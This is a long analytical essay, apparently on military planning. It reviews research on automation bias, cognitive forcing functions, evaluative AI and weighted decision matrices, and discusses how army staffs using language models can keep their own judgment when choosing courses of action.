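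The evidence for a trade-off between how well a forcing function works and how much people like it comes mainly from correlations. People who trusted or liked a system more tended to do worse when its advice was wrong. That could happen even if forcing functions annoyed nobody, because people who trust an AI more will accept more of its wrong advice with any interface. The correlation is a reason not to choose a procedure by how much people like it, but it doesn't show that an effective procedure has to be unpopular.

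Participants also gave their ratings after a task of about 15 minutes, with only a small bonus at stake. Officers who face the same step every day for months may come to feel differently about it, and the experiment doesn't show whether they would view it more or less favorably.

### Who benefits

Buçinca and colleagues also examined who benefited from forcing. They used four questions to measure *need for cognition*, a stable personality trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. The higher-scoring half did better at the task overall, finding the right ingredient 67% of the time, compared with 44% for the other half.

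When the AI was wrong, forcing functions raised the high scorers' rate of fully correct choices from 2% to 11%. The low scorers' rate rose from 3% to 6%, which was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing functions mostly help people who already like to think hard, and warn that this could widen the gap between the two groups.

The two groups' results were more similar on the first half of the task, finding the right ingredient despite wrong advice. High scorers improved from 8% to 29% and low scorers from 9% to 26%, both significant gains. Forcing seems to have helped both groups notice that something was wrong, while high scorers were better at working out what to do instead. A similar gap could appear among planners if some officers can see that the model's plan puts the main effort in the wrong place but can't design a better one, a skill that a forcing function does not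 supply.

With forcing functions, the high scorers' trust fell from 3.89 to 3.56 and their willingness to use the system fell from 3.75 to 3.44, both significant drops. The low scorers' ratings hardly changed. If officers in planning jobs tend to enjoy hard thinking, which is plausible but which this experiment did not test, a headquarters should expect its planners to benefit from forcing functions and to complain about them. Buçinca and colleagues suggest stricter steps for people who enjoy hard thinking less, since those people seem to tolerate them. In a headquarters, this would mean giving officers different procedures based on a personality test, which a chief of staff seems unlikely to do.

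### Waiting for advice, or asking for it

A delay gives people time to form their own guess, which they can then check against the advice. Thirty seconds was long for a question about a photograph, roughly as long as people spent on an average question in the study. The same 30 seconds would do nothing for a planner waiting for a COA. To have a comparable effect, the delay would need to last about as long as the staff takes to sketch its own COA, and the officers would need to spend that time on the problem, which a delay alone does not make them do.

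The people in the experiment were also willing to wait because they believed the AI was still working. Officers know that a language model answers in seconds or minutes, so a longer delay would look arbitrary. Scheduling the release of the model's draft in the planning timeline, after the staff's own sketch is due, would be more honest and probably easier to enforce.

Showing advice only on request might make people more willing to consider it, because they sometimes resist advice they did not ask for, especially when it contradicts their first idea. Buçinca and colleagues regarded this as a light form of forcing, and evidence from physicians suggests that it offers little protection by itself. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed written cases and could consult ChatGPT. Half received error-free recommendations,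 and half received some with deliberate errors. According to NEJM Clinician, all of them had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy, and about 70% chose to consult the model.

The physicians with error-free recommendations scored 85%, and those exposed to errors scored 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 points. The model's errors considerably lowered scores even though the physicians had been trained in its weaknesses and were free to ignore it. Since both groups could choose whether to consult the model, the trial doesn't show whether physicians would have done worse if the advice had appeared automatically.

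A chatbot gives advice only when someone asks for it, so a staff that uses one would already have something close to the form that helped in the experiment. To add any protection, a rule would have to limit when officers may ask, for instance only after they have read the order from higher headquarters.

### Updating an answer when the advice is text

Trials that vary whether people answer before or after seeing AI advice have tested the "update" design more thoroughly than the 2021 experiment did, but mostly with short answers that people could simply keep or replace. A plan is a long text, and people who are shown a second one can keep both.

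Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) observed this in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. Thirty-four people each completed eight tasks, working with a language model to write answers to employees' questions from a reference document on matters such as child care benefits. Some of the model's responses contained hallucinations (statements that the document did not support). The researchers tested three forcing functions, which they named Highlighting, Formulate and Read First.

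The forcing functions improved the overall quality of the text but did not significantly reduce the damage from hallucinations. People often had a correct answer and then added the model's response to it, even when the two conflicted. In the Formulate condition, participants used more of the model's text on tasks without the forcing function. The researchers think these participants were probably saving effort to make up for their earlier work.

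Both behaviors would matter in a headquarters. A staff that has written its own concept could paste in the model's fires or logistics paragraphs, producing an order in which one paragraph needs a bridge intact and another has the artillery destroy it. Measuring how much of the staff's own plan survived would not reveal the conflict, because all of it would still be there, so someone has to read the merged plan for contradictions. And if officers do save effort after a demanding step, a strict procedure for the COA could lead to careless work on the order that follows. The study had 34 participants and involved a different kind of writing, so it gives reason to watch for these problems but is not yet evidence that staffs have them.

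### Partial explanations and the cost of checking

Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to work it out themselves. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making (2025)* tested this in two online studies. In the first, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network of points. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Everyone received a suggested solution with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

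Partial explanations reduced reliance on wrong suggestions compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. This fits poorly with the theory behind forcing functions, under which partial explanations should work better because the gap makes people think. People with a high need for cognition again gained more from the explanations.

A simpler account is that people check advice when the benefit of checking is worth the effort. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, reported in *Explanations can reduce overreliance on AI systems during decision-making*. Overreliance varied with how hard the task was, how hard the explanation was to follow, and how much money people could earn by being right. They suggest that explanations failed in some earlier studies partly because they did not make the AI's answer much easier to verify.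 On this view, showing a complete route with the length of each link helps because anyone can check the total by adding up the lengths.

If so, the best support should depend on the task. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found signs that it does. They compared what people did with an AI's answer when it came alone or with various kinds of extra information, but did not test forcing functions. One study used visual puzzles in which people infer a missing panel from a pattern. Another used logic questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test. The researchers selected the questions so that the AI was right on 60% of them.

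| Task and support | Agreed with the AI when it was right | Found the right answer when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles, explanation written by a language model | 84% | 16% |
| Visual puzzles, AI's probability for each option | 76% | 38% |
| Logic questions, AI's answer only | 63% | 28% |
| Logic questions, explanation written by a language model | 89% | 48% |
| Logic questions, explanation written by an expert | 68% | 36% |
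| Logic questions, AI's probability for each option | 55% | 35% |

On the logic questions, the language model's explanations helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. People who saw them were 72.5% accurate, the only group to beat the AI's 60%. On the visual puzzles, people who saw the same kind of explanation recovered from errors least often, although the differences between types of support were not statistically significant. Each group had only 20 people.

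One likely reason is that a reader can check a verbal argument against the text of a logic question, but can't easily check a verbal account of a visual pattern. In a smaller study of the puzzles, Cohen and colleagues showed people the AI's answer first and its explanation afterwards. Accuracy rose from 37% to 50% when people saw the answer and stayed there when they saw the explanation, but their confidence rose only after the explanation.

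A military plan contains some claims that officers can check and others that they can't easily check. An officer can check whether a convoy of a given length clears a road in the time the model allows, and a full calculation makes that easier. A claim that the enemy will hold his reserve in the east until noon is harder to check, and a fluent explanation may only make the staff more confident in it. Staff should ask the model to show all its reasoning when they can check it, but they need something other than a longer explanation when they can't.

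### Asking what the advice takes for granted

People can also be told to look for faults. None of the three forcing designs reported in the 2021 experiment did this, although several accounts could suggest otherwise, and Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) describe the experiment as having required people to consider why a suggestion might be wrong. The experiment by Ghosh and colleagues is a better test of this instruction, and it is the closest of all these studies to staff work because people were reviewing plans.

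Before writing a text, the AI listed the steps it intended to follow, for example to analyze a long set of product reviews, so these were not plans for an operation. The 214 participants received the plan together with a draft. Three groups had to answer short questions about the plan before reviewing the draft. One identified the plan's hidden assumptions, another said how the result would change if a key step were different, and the third did both in turn. A control group did neither.

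The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, and it did not increase the mental effort people reported. Adding the "what if" question to it seems not to have helped and may have done harm. But participants thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so their opinion was again a poor guide to what worked. The study also included interviews with 12 people who thought aloud as they used both questions.

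The question about assumptions would fit easily into the MDMP, since staffs already list and review assumptions during mission analysis. An officer could write down three things that must be true for the model's COA to work, and the intelligence section could say whether each one is. The "what if" question resembles a small wargame, which the staff will hold later anyway. The study tested only a single written question about a writing plan, which is far less than a full wargame, so it doesn't show that wargaming is unhelpful. But the result for the combination is a reason not to add every available prompt to the same form.

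People answer the questions with the model's plan in front of them, so they may examine its assumptions without ever thinking of a plan the model left out. Asking people for their own answer before they see the plan does not have this limit.

### Pointing to the cases that need attention

Every step described so far slows people down equally whether the advice is good or bad. Slowing them down only when the advice is likely to be wrong would be more efficient. Buçinca and colleagues proposed research on forcing functions that appear selectively.

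*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial of a similar approach with 72 physicians trained in AI. Each physician evaluated six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put a clinically significant error into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations. The treatment group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks, and an accuracy score with a red, yellow or green signal for each case. Three language models from different families produced the ratings used for the score.

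Physicians with these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is encouraging, because the participants were professionals working with a recent model. But besides prompting physicians to think, the cues also indicated which recommendations to doubt, so the trial can't show how much of the gain came from extra thought and how much from extra information. The reported result also combines three sound recommendations with three flawed ones, so it doesn't separate better use of right advice from better resistance to wrong advice. Half the recommendations were wrong by design, and warnings are more useful at that error rate than with a model that rarely errs.

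Cohen and colleagues used existing answers to their visual puzzles to calculate how well a selective rule would have done, though no one has yet worked under such a rule. It accepted the AI's answer whenever the AI gave its top option a much higher probability than the next, and otherwise kept the person's answer. The rule would have been right 69.5% of the time, compared with 60.5% for the people who saw the same probabilities and decided for themselves. The whole gain came from using right advice more often. The rule followed the AI's right answers 95% of the time, compared with 76% for the people, but was right slightly less often than they were when the AI was wrong (31% against 38%).

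A headquarters could ask two or three other models to rate a draft COA and have officers look hardest at the parts with low ratings. Unlike a diagnosis, a COA usually can't be compared with a known answer, so nobody would know how well the ratings predict a bad plan. Models trained on similar material may also miss the same errors, and would then give high ratings to the parts the staff most needs to check.

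### Whether the extra time explains the effect

All of these steps make people stop, and perhaps stopping is all that matters. A contributor to a statistics blog at Columbia University, who signs as Jessica, describes feeling disappointed when reading such studies and asks whether interrupting people is really enough. If so, the particular design matters little, and a headquarters could replace an elaborate procedure with a compulsory pause.

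The 2021 experiment gives this objection some support, since a plain 30-second wait did not do significantly worse than the other two designs. But participants couldn't see the advice during the wait, so they had both extra time and a chance to think without an anchor. To separate these two effects, researchers would need a group that sees the advice immediately but can't answer for 30 seconds, which Buçinca and colleagues did not report.

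Other results are hard to explain by time alone. The radiologists who recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's flags were less influenced by them, yet took no longer per image than those who saw the flags from the start. In the experiment on AI-written plans, answering two questions presumably took longer than answering one, but it worked no better and perhaps worse. How people used the time seems to have mattered, although the first comparison involved only 19 radiologists and neither study set out to test whether time alone explains the results.

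Jessica replies that researchers should treat the interruption as a baseline. If a simple "stop and think" message accounts for part of the improvement, they should measure that part and credit a more elaborate design only with what it adds. An army could do the same in an exercise with three groups of staffs. The first would receive the model's draft but could not approve it for an hour. The second would spend that hour listing the draft's assumptions, and the third would spend it sketching a plan of their own before opening the draft. If the staffs that only waited found as many of the errors planted in the draft as the others did, the army would have little reason to require more than the wait.

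## Showing options without a recommendation

Delaying a model's recommendation, showing it only on request, or having people write their own answer first changes when they see the recommendation, but most still see it eventually. Miller (2023), in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, proposed that decision tools should usually not give a recommendation. In his "evaluative AI" approach, the tool presents evidence for and against each option, and people choose. One experiment found that this made people less likely to follow wrong advice, while another found no benefit. In a headquarters, the way a model describes the options can still reveal which one it favors, and a fast model can produce far more options than the staff can read.

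### Evidence instead of an answer

Miller compares two friends with good judgment, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then defends that advice. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller asked the audience at a talk to choose between them, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Miller thinks that most AI tools that explain their recommendations resemble Bluster, and that a cognitive forcing function only makes Bluster pause before giving an opinion.

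Miller's example is a tool for diagnosing skin lesions that covers seven possible conditions. The tool highlights the three most likely, and the doctor decides which to examine. For basal cell carcinoma, it lists the evidence for (the lesion's position on the back, its color, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and a recent change of color). The tool may filter out unlikely options, but he warns that showing probabilities could fix people's attention on the most likely one, much as a recommendation does.

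With this approach, the model could write several COAs and set out the evidence on each, or the staff could write the COAs and ask the model to criticize them. The second method is closer to what Prudence does and keeps the model from supplying the options, but the staff may never see a good option it did not think of.

Keeping an open mind about every option may not be enough. Miller describes a study by Rudolph of doctors training in anesthesiology. Those who fixated on their first idea did badly, but those who stayed open to all the possibilities did not do much better. The best decisions came from doctors who settled on an idea early and then looked for evidence against it. If the same is true of planners, a staff should choose its own preferred option and then use the model's evidence to challenge it.

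Miller intends evaluative AI for infrequent decisions with medium or high stakes, where people have time to explore. He accepts that it will probably take more mental effort than a recommendation, and *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) adds that decision makers may prefer the easier approach. The stakes in choosing a COA are high enough, but a brigade with eight hours to issue its order may not have time to explore.

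### Two experiments with different results

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) asked 302 lay people to judge whether the price of each of 12 houses was low, medium or high. Participants saw six features of each house, such as its age and location, and divided 100 points among the three answers according to how likely each seemed. The researchers chose the houses so that the AI was wrong about half of them.

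The AI calculated a weight of evidence for each feature:

weight of evidence = log (probability of the feature if the answer is right / probability of the feature if the answer is wrong)

A positive weight supports the answer and a negative one counts against it. Suppose an enemy who plans to attack in the north would move bridging equipment there 60% of the time, and an enemy with other plans would do so 20% of the time. The ratio of these probabilities is 3, so seeing the equipment there supports the northern attack.

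One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence about it. A second saw the same evidence without the answer. The third, which tested evaluative AI, saw evidence about all three possible answers but no recommendation.

| | AI's answer with evidence | Same evidence, answer hidden | Evidence on all three answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the AI's answer when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Rejected the AI's answer when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
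| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Minutes to finish | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probability people gave and the outcome, counted as 1 or 0. Evaluative AI improved this score by a small but statistically significant amount and took no more time. Hiding the answer seems to account for nearly all of the fall in overreliance, since the second group improved as much as the third. Showing evidence on every option instead helped people recognize more of the AI's right answers.

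Compared with a recommendation, evaluative AI lowered agreement with wrong answers by about 21 percentage points and agreement with right ones by about 7. If everyone who avoided a wrong answer then found the right one, the two approaches would be equally accurate with an AI that is right about 76% of the time. Some people will have picked the other wrong answer, so the break-even accuracy is probably lower.

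*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. In this experiment, 375 people in Germany read 20 facts, such as age and education, about each of four individuals and estimated the probability that each earned more than the median income. The AI was right about 15 of the 20 individuals from whom the four were drawn. Participants in the evaluative group clicked one button to see the evidence for a high income and another to see the evidence against it.

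| | No AI | Recommendation only | Recommendation and evidence | Evidence shown | Evidence on request (evaluative AI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.200 | 0.173 | 0.201 | 0.185 | 0.230 |
| Seconds per estimate | 41 | 41 | 57 | 56 | 52 |
| Facts people said they had used | 3.1 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 1.7 | 1.6 |

The evaluative group had the worst average score, only slightly better than the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%. But the differences between groups were not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that evaluative AI did harm. The evaluative group took about a quarter longer than the group given only a recommendation but, contrary to what Miller expected, did not report a higher mental workload.

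Miller's audience overwhelmingly preferred Prudence, but only 63% of the evaluative group, who used a tool of that kind, opened the evidence in every round. Participants in every AI group also mentioned fewer facts about the individuals than people working alone did. Withholding the recommendation therefore did not get people to think about the case as they would have without AI.

The two results may differ because the AIs differed in accuracy. The AI in the house experiment was wrong half the time, which favors any design that makes people follow it less. Kornowicz's AI was right 75% of the time, close to the level at which the house experiment implies that the advantage of withholding the recommendation disappears. The tasks and displays also differed, so accuracy is only one possible explanation. Still, it suggests that a headquarters should know how often its model's first choice is good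 before deciding to withhold it.

The evidence applies better to judging what the enemy intends than to choosing a friendly COA. A hypothesis about enemy intent can be true or false, like a diagnosis, so an intelligence section could use evidence for and against each possibility much as Miller describes. A friendly COA is something the commander can make happen, so the points for and against it are advantages, disadvantages and risks, which have no common scale like the weight of evidence. Neither experiment tested that kind of choice.

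### How a ranking comes back

A display without a recommendation can still reveal how the AI ranks the options. In the house experiment, the AI's answer was in effect the one with the largest total weight of evidence, so anyone could work it out by adding up the plus and minus signs. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. According to Le and colleagues, every participant who saw the evidence on all three answers chose medium, but the actual price was high.

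The order of the list can have a similar effect. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) found that people choosing songs from lists favored the early positions much more than most language models did. In one part of the study, each model saw the titles in a different random order, so that the preference for early positions fell on different songs.

A staff could do the same by giving each officer the COAs in a different order. Officers might still favor the COA they read first, but they would no longer all favor the same one. This doesn't help a commander who reads the list alone, who would still favor whichever COA happened to come first. That commander could instead reread the COAs in reverse order before deciding.

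People may also favor an option because its description is longer or more detailed. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people followed an AI's predictions more often when a language model explained them, and that much of the increase came from following wrong predictions. Accuracy did not change meaningfully. The explanations supported a single prediction, so this is indirect evidence about lists of options, but a COA with a vivid account of how the battle unfolds could well gain an unfair advantage over one described in three dry lines.

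The obvious remedy is a common template, with the same headings and word limit for every COA. The template should not require the same number of points for and against each one, because a model that has to find four advantages and four drawbacks for every plan will make a poor plan look about as good as a sound one.

Option names can also steer readers. A staff choosing between "decisive envelopment" and "limited frontal attack" can guess which one the writer prefers. Labeling the options with randomly assigned letters would avoid this. These precautions are easy to take, but neither experiment on evaluative AI tested names or templates.

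Withholding a recommendation doesn't help when the list contains one good option and two weak ones. The staffs Brender describes produced such lists without any AI model, with one directed course of action (COA) and two throwaways. A model asked for three COAs could do the same by developing its first option fully and adding two weak ones to reach three. An officer could ask when each COA would be the best of the three, and replace any that never would be.

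It is hard to tell whether an unranked set of options has influenced a staff. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that agreement is a poor measure when a model presents arguments for several options and recommends none. A headquarters could have the model record its ranking separately, then ask a few officers who haven't seen it to guess which of three COAs the model ranked first. If they are right much more than a third of the time, either the presentation reveals the favorite or that COA is plainly better. Repeating the test with the order and names changed would help to tell which.

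### The staff still has to recommend

Army doctrine requires the staff to recommend a COA to the commander, not just list the options. Under Field Manual 5-0, the staff compares the COAs and recommends the one it prefers in a decision briefing. If the staff can't agree, the chief of staff or executive officer decides which COA to recommend. The staff also recommends a COA under Joint Publication 5-0, the manual for planning that involves several services. The commander can accept the recommendation, change it or reject every COA.

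The staff's recommendation to the commander is separate from any recommendation the model makes to the staff. A headquarters can withhold the model's recommendation and still meet its doctrinal duty to give the commander one, but the officers then have to rank the COAs themselves, for instance by scoring them in a decision matrix. The procedure achieves nothing if they run short of time and ask the model which COA it would choose.

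The best reason to withhold the model's ranking is that the commander needs the staff's own judgment. Officers who have seen the ranking may just repeat it, and the commander cannot tell whether they would have recommended the northern attack without it. If they rank the COAs themselves, they can explain what was wrong with the ones they rejected. Judging by the house experiment, they are also more likely to notice when the model's first choice is bad.

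However, a ranking from a model that judges plans well is useful information, and a staff that never sees it will sometimes recommend a worse COA. In Kornowicz's experiment, people who saw only a recommendation had the best average score and took no longer than people without AI, although their advantage in accuracy could be due to chance. A recommendation may also be less dangerous for plans than for single answers. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), which studied people choosing several investment funds and how much to put in each, suggests that people are more likely to simply accept or reject a recommendation when the task has only one answer. With a plan, a staff can accept the model's fire support and reject its route. Officers can also argue with an explicit recommendation, but they may never notice a preference implied by the order or wording of a list.

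Both arguments support using human-first sequencing for the ranking. Once the officers have ranked the COAs, the chief of staff could open the model's ranking and ask them to explain any difference before they brief the commander. This takes little time when the rankings match, but officers may be as slow to change their ranking as the radiologists were to change their diagnoses.

### Three hundred plans for each problem

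An unranked set of options works only if people can read all of it. In 2025, the US Air Force ran DASH-2, an experiment in which software helped crews match aircraft and weapons to targets. According to Henley's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, two vendors each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent one minute on each solution would need five hours for a single problem and 100 hours for all 20.

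In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Maj. Gen. Robert Claude, a member of the team behind the experiment, says that people wrote three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools generated ten in about eight seconds. But the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable", and the errors were subtle, such as failing to choose the right kind of sensor for the weather. If an officer needs more than about 1.6 minutes to check each plan, checking all ten takes longer than people took to write three.

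This seems to conflict with the official account, in which the software was about as accurate as people. Both could be true if the crews' plans also had flaws, but neither source gives enough detail to tell. Henley also mentions a case in which one change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Even at 90%, 30 plans in a set of 300 would be invalid. The vendors had only two weeks to build their tools, however, so these error rates are weak evidence of how a finished system would perform.

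Somebody has to remove those plans, and doctrine already has tests for it. The Sri Lanka Navy and the US Army use the same five tests and apply them before wargaming. US joint doctrine uses "adequate" for what the Army calls "suitable". The definition of completeness below follows the Marine Corps Association's *The Marine Corps Planning Process*.

| Test | What it asks | Who should apply it |
|---|---|---|
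| Suitable | Would the COA accomplish the mission within the commander's intent and guidance? | Planners |
| Feasible | Does the force have the time, space and means? | Software for the arithmetic, specialists for the rest |
| Acceptable | Is the likely gain worth the cost and risk? | The commander, or the staff within limits the commander has set |
| Distinguishable | Does the COA differ significantly from the others? | Software to group similar plans, planners to decide which differences matter |
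| Complete | Does the COA address all the tasks? | Software, using a task list that the staff wrote |

The last column is based on what each test requires, not on doctrine, which does not assign the tests this way. Software can check fuel, distances and lists of tasks quickly and without tiring, but a specialist also has to check feasibility, because the DASH-2 tools let through the wrong sensor for the weather. Acceptability depends on what the commander is willing to lose, and Miller concedes that even evaluative AI does not help people decide what they value.

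The tests are pass/fail and were designed for the handful of COAs that a staff can write. If 70% of 300 plans are sound, 210 could pass the first three tests and the last. A staff that can develop only three of them has to drop the other 207 for some other reason. Choosing which three to keep means ranking the plans, so if the model chooses, its shortlist is a recommendation.

The shortlist may even contain a higher proportion of bad plans than the full list. A plan that ignores the weather may need fewer aircraft than one that allows for it, so sorting by speed or cost would rank the first plan higher. *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) found that language models chose less accurately as the number of options grew, and that they favored options near the start of the list. With 160 options, splitting the list into smaller groups or comparing the options in several orders raised accuracy by roughly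 20 percentage points over a single pass. The tasks included answering questions and working with medical data, but not judging plans.

Distinguishability is the most useful of the five tests for cutting down a long list. Most of the 300 solutions to one problem are probably variations on a few ideas, such as the same strike with a different aircraft. Software could group them by idea, planners could choose which groups to consider, and a random draw could pick a sound plan from each chosen group. The draw might miss the best version of an idea, but the staff can improve the plan after choosing the idea.

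The staff should also read a random sample of the plans that the software rejected, to check whether it is discarding good ones. If one in ten rejected plans is sound, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them. Reading a sample also takes much less work than reading every rejected plan.

A broad COA for a brigade is much larger than a match of weapons to targets, so a staff would rarely want 300 of them. Asking the model for only three reduces the reading, but the model then determines which three the staff sees, and the staff cannot inspect plans that were never written. The staff can keep control of that choice by naming the approaches itself, such as an attack in the north, an attack in the south and a defense, and having the model develop one COA for each.

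## Comparing options with weighted decision matrices

A weighted decision matrix requires the staff to score every course of action (COA) on the same criteria before choosing one. This should make it harder to accept a model's recommendation without examining the alternatives. But the totals depend on criteria, weights and scores that a model can influence, and adding even a weak option can change which COA ranks first. In the most closely related experiments, with intelligence analysts and with people checking facts, structured comparison did not make people more accurate.

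### Criteria, weights and scores

The first step is to choose the criteria. An Army staff proposes them during mission analysis. In Marine Corps University's planning course lesson *4-58 COA Eval Criteria*, the commander specifies them later, after course of action (COA) development and just before the wargame. The commander considers tempo, risk, logistic supportability, political considerations, friendly casualties, and how well each COA deals with the enemy's main sources of strength.

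Each criterion then gets a weight for its importance. After the wargame, officers score the COAs on each criterion. A simple method is to use ranks, so that with three COAs the best on a criterion gets 3 points and the worst gets 1. The staff then adds up:

total for a COA = sum over all criteria of (weight × score)

Suppose a brigade gives surprise a weight of 3, and sustainment (keeping the force supplied) and simplicity a weight of 2 each.

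| | Surprise (weight 3) | Sustainment (weight 2) | Simplicity (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 17 |
| COA 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 15 |
| COA 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

COA 1 wins with 3 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 2 × 2 = 17.

Some staffs number the ranks the other way. Captain Jonathan Schropfer, writing in the *Army Chemical Review* in 2016, describes a matrix in which the best COA gets 1 and the lowest total wins. The brigade's totals would be 11, 13 and 18, and the COAs would rank in the same order. But if an officer pastes a model's scores, with 3 as best, into a table where the lowest total wins, the worst COA ranks first.

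### How a weak option can decide the winner

COA 3 is worse than COA 1 on all three criteria, so no commander who accepted these scores would choose it. But if the staff removes COA 3 and ranks the other two again, with 2 points for the better one, the winner changes.

| | Surprise (weight 3) | Sustainment (weight 2) | Simplicity (weight 2) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COA 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
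| COA 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 11 |

This effect, known as rank reversal, occurs even though neither plan has changed, because ranks record the order of the COAs but not the distance between them. On surprise, COA 3 falls between the other two and increases COA 1's lead over COA 2 from one point to two. On the other criteria, COA 3 comes last, so COA 2 still leads COA 1 by one point. COA 1 therefore gains 6 weighted points on surprise with COA 3 in the table and 3 without it, but loses 4 on the other criteria in both cases.

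The throwaway COAs that Brender saw staffs produce could therefore affect the decision even though nobody took them seriously. A weak plan that a model adds to fill out a list of three could have the same effect without anyone intending it. An officer who wanted COA 1 to win could also bias the decision deliberately by asking the model for another option that would help COA 1.

Schropfer's article deals with the related mistake of weighting one criterion so heavily that the others stop mattering. His remedy is to keep the highest weight at least 1 below the sum of the others. In his example, one COA is better on the most important criterion and the other is better on everything else. With a top weight of 6 and other weights totaling 6, the two COAs tie at 18. With a top weight of 5, the COA that is better on everything else wins, 16 to 17.

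The brigade's weights pass this test, since 3 is less than 2 + 2. But the rule works only for two COAs. With three, a COA can be two places ahead on the top criterion and only one place behind on each of the others, so the top weight has to be less than half the sum of the other weights. For the brigade, half the sum is 2, so its top weight of 3 is too high. If the staff cuts the weight of surprise to 2, COA 1 and COA 2 tie at 14.

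### Where a model's favorite enters the table

According to the U.S. Army's *MDMP & Risk*, the problem statement, the initial risk estimate and the evaluation criteria are nearly the same list of risks in different formats, and the same people should write all three together. If so, a model that drafts the problem statement has also largely drafted the criteria. Settling the criteria early would then give little protection against anchoring, unless the staff also wrote the problem statement without the model.

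A proposed list of criteria can favor one COA without looking biased. Suppose a model suggests replacing simplicity with two criteria, ease of command and ease of movement, each with a weight of 2. If the COAs rank on both as they did on simplicity, the change in effect doubles the weight of simplicity, and COA 1 and COA 2 tie at 21.

Weights are even easier to skew, because few officers could say in advance whether surprise deserves a 2 or a 3. In the three-option table, that choice determines whether COA 1 wins or ties. An officer who has already read a persuasive case for COA 1 will tend to consider surprise important and can choose the 3 in good faith.

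A model will probably have the most influence on the scores, since filling in a table is tedious and a model can do it in seconds. A score on the screen can anchor an officer like any other early number, and one score may be enough to change the result. If the staff decides that COA 2 offers more surprise than COA 3 and swaps their ranks on that criterion, COA 2 beats COA 1 by 18 to 17, although COA 1 is still the best on surprise. If the same model wrote and scored the COAs, the scores are not an independent check, because a mistaken belief about the enemy could appear in both.

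### Making the totals harder to bend

The simplest remedy is to have the commander approve the weights before anyone opens the model's COAs, and to record when this happened. That way, the model's recommendation cannot influence the weights. If a wargame later reveals something nobody had considered, such as a single bridge that all the supplies must cross, the staff should be free to add a criterion, but it should show the commander the totals with and without it.

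Ranks can also exaggerate small differences between COAs, and fixing the weights doesn't correct this. If all three COAs offer almost the same surprise, ranking still scores them 3, 2 and 1, and the heaviest weight then multiplies a trivial difference.

Measured values help with this. The staff could score each COA from 0 to 10 on each criterion and define the ends of the scale beforehand. For sustainment, 10 might mean that the force carries all the fuel it needs, and 0 that it needs resupply every six hours. Suppose COA 1 scores 8, 5 and 6 on the three criteria and COA 2 scores 3, 6 and 7. COA 1 then wins by 46 to 35 with or without COA 3, because its large advantage in surprise outweighs two small disadvantages. The ends of the scale have to stay fixed, because if 10 means "the best COA on this list" and 0 means "the worst", a weak option can change the result again.

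Surprise and simplicity have no natural unit, so their scores remain judgments even on a scale of 0 to 10. Planners may also give too much attention to whatever they can count. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) describes how the Pentagon under Robert McNamara used counts of enemy dead to measure progress in Vietnam. Units inflated the counts to please their superiors, and a later study found that only 2% of American commanders had considered the counts an effective measure. But Gallitelli also cites work on 752 battles that supports using force ratios and rates of advance. A staff could enter measurements for fuel, distance and time, and mark the other scores as judgments.

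Independent scoring takes little effort. In the brigade's table, each officer would write down nine scores before seeing anyone else's, including the model's. If the officers also don't know which COAs the model wrote, they can't favor or penalize a COA because the model wrote it. The chief of staff can then average the scores and have the officers discuss the cells where they disagree most.

Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, provide some support for combining judgments in this way. They adjusted analysts' probabilities to make them logically consistent and then combined them across several analysts, which cut error by 61%. Part of this gain came from the adjustment, which has no equivalent for COA scores, so a staff should not expect an improvement of that size.

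After totaling the scores, the staff should check how easily the winner changes. It can raise or lower each weight by one, drop each losing COA and rank the rest again, and swap any ranks that were close. COA 1 loses its lead under all three kinds of change. The staff can then tell the commander that, on ranks alone, COA 1 beats COA 2 only if surprise matters more than sustainment and simplicity combined, and that the weights the commander approved imply it does not. This is more useful than reporting "17 to 15". Software can run these checks almost instantly, but they can't reveal a missing criterion or a COA that nobody wrote.

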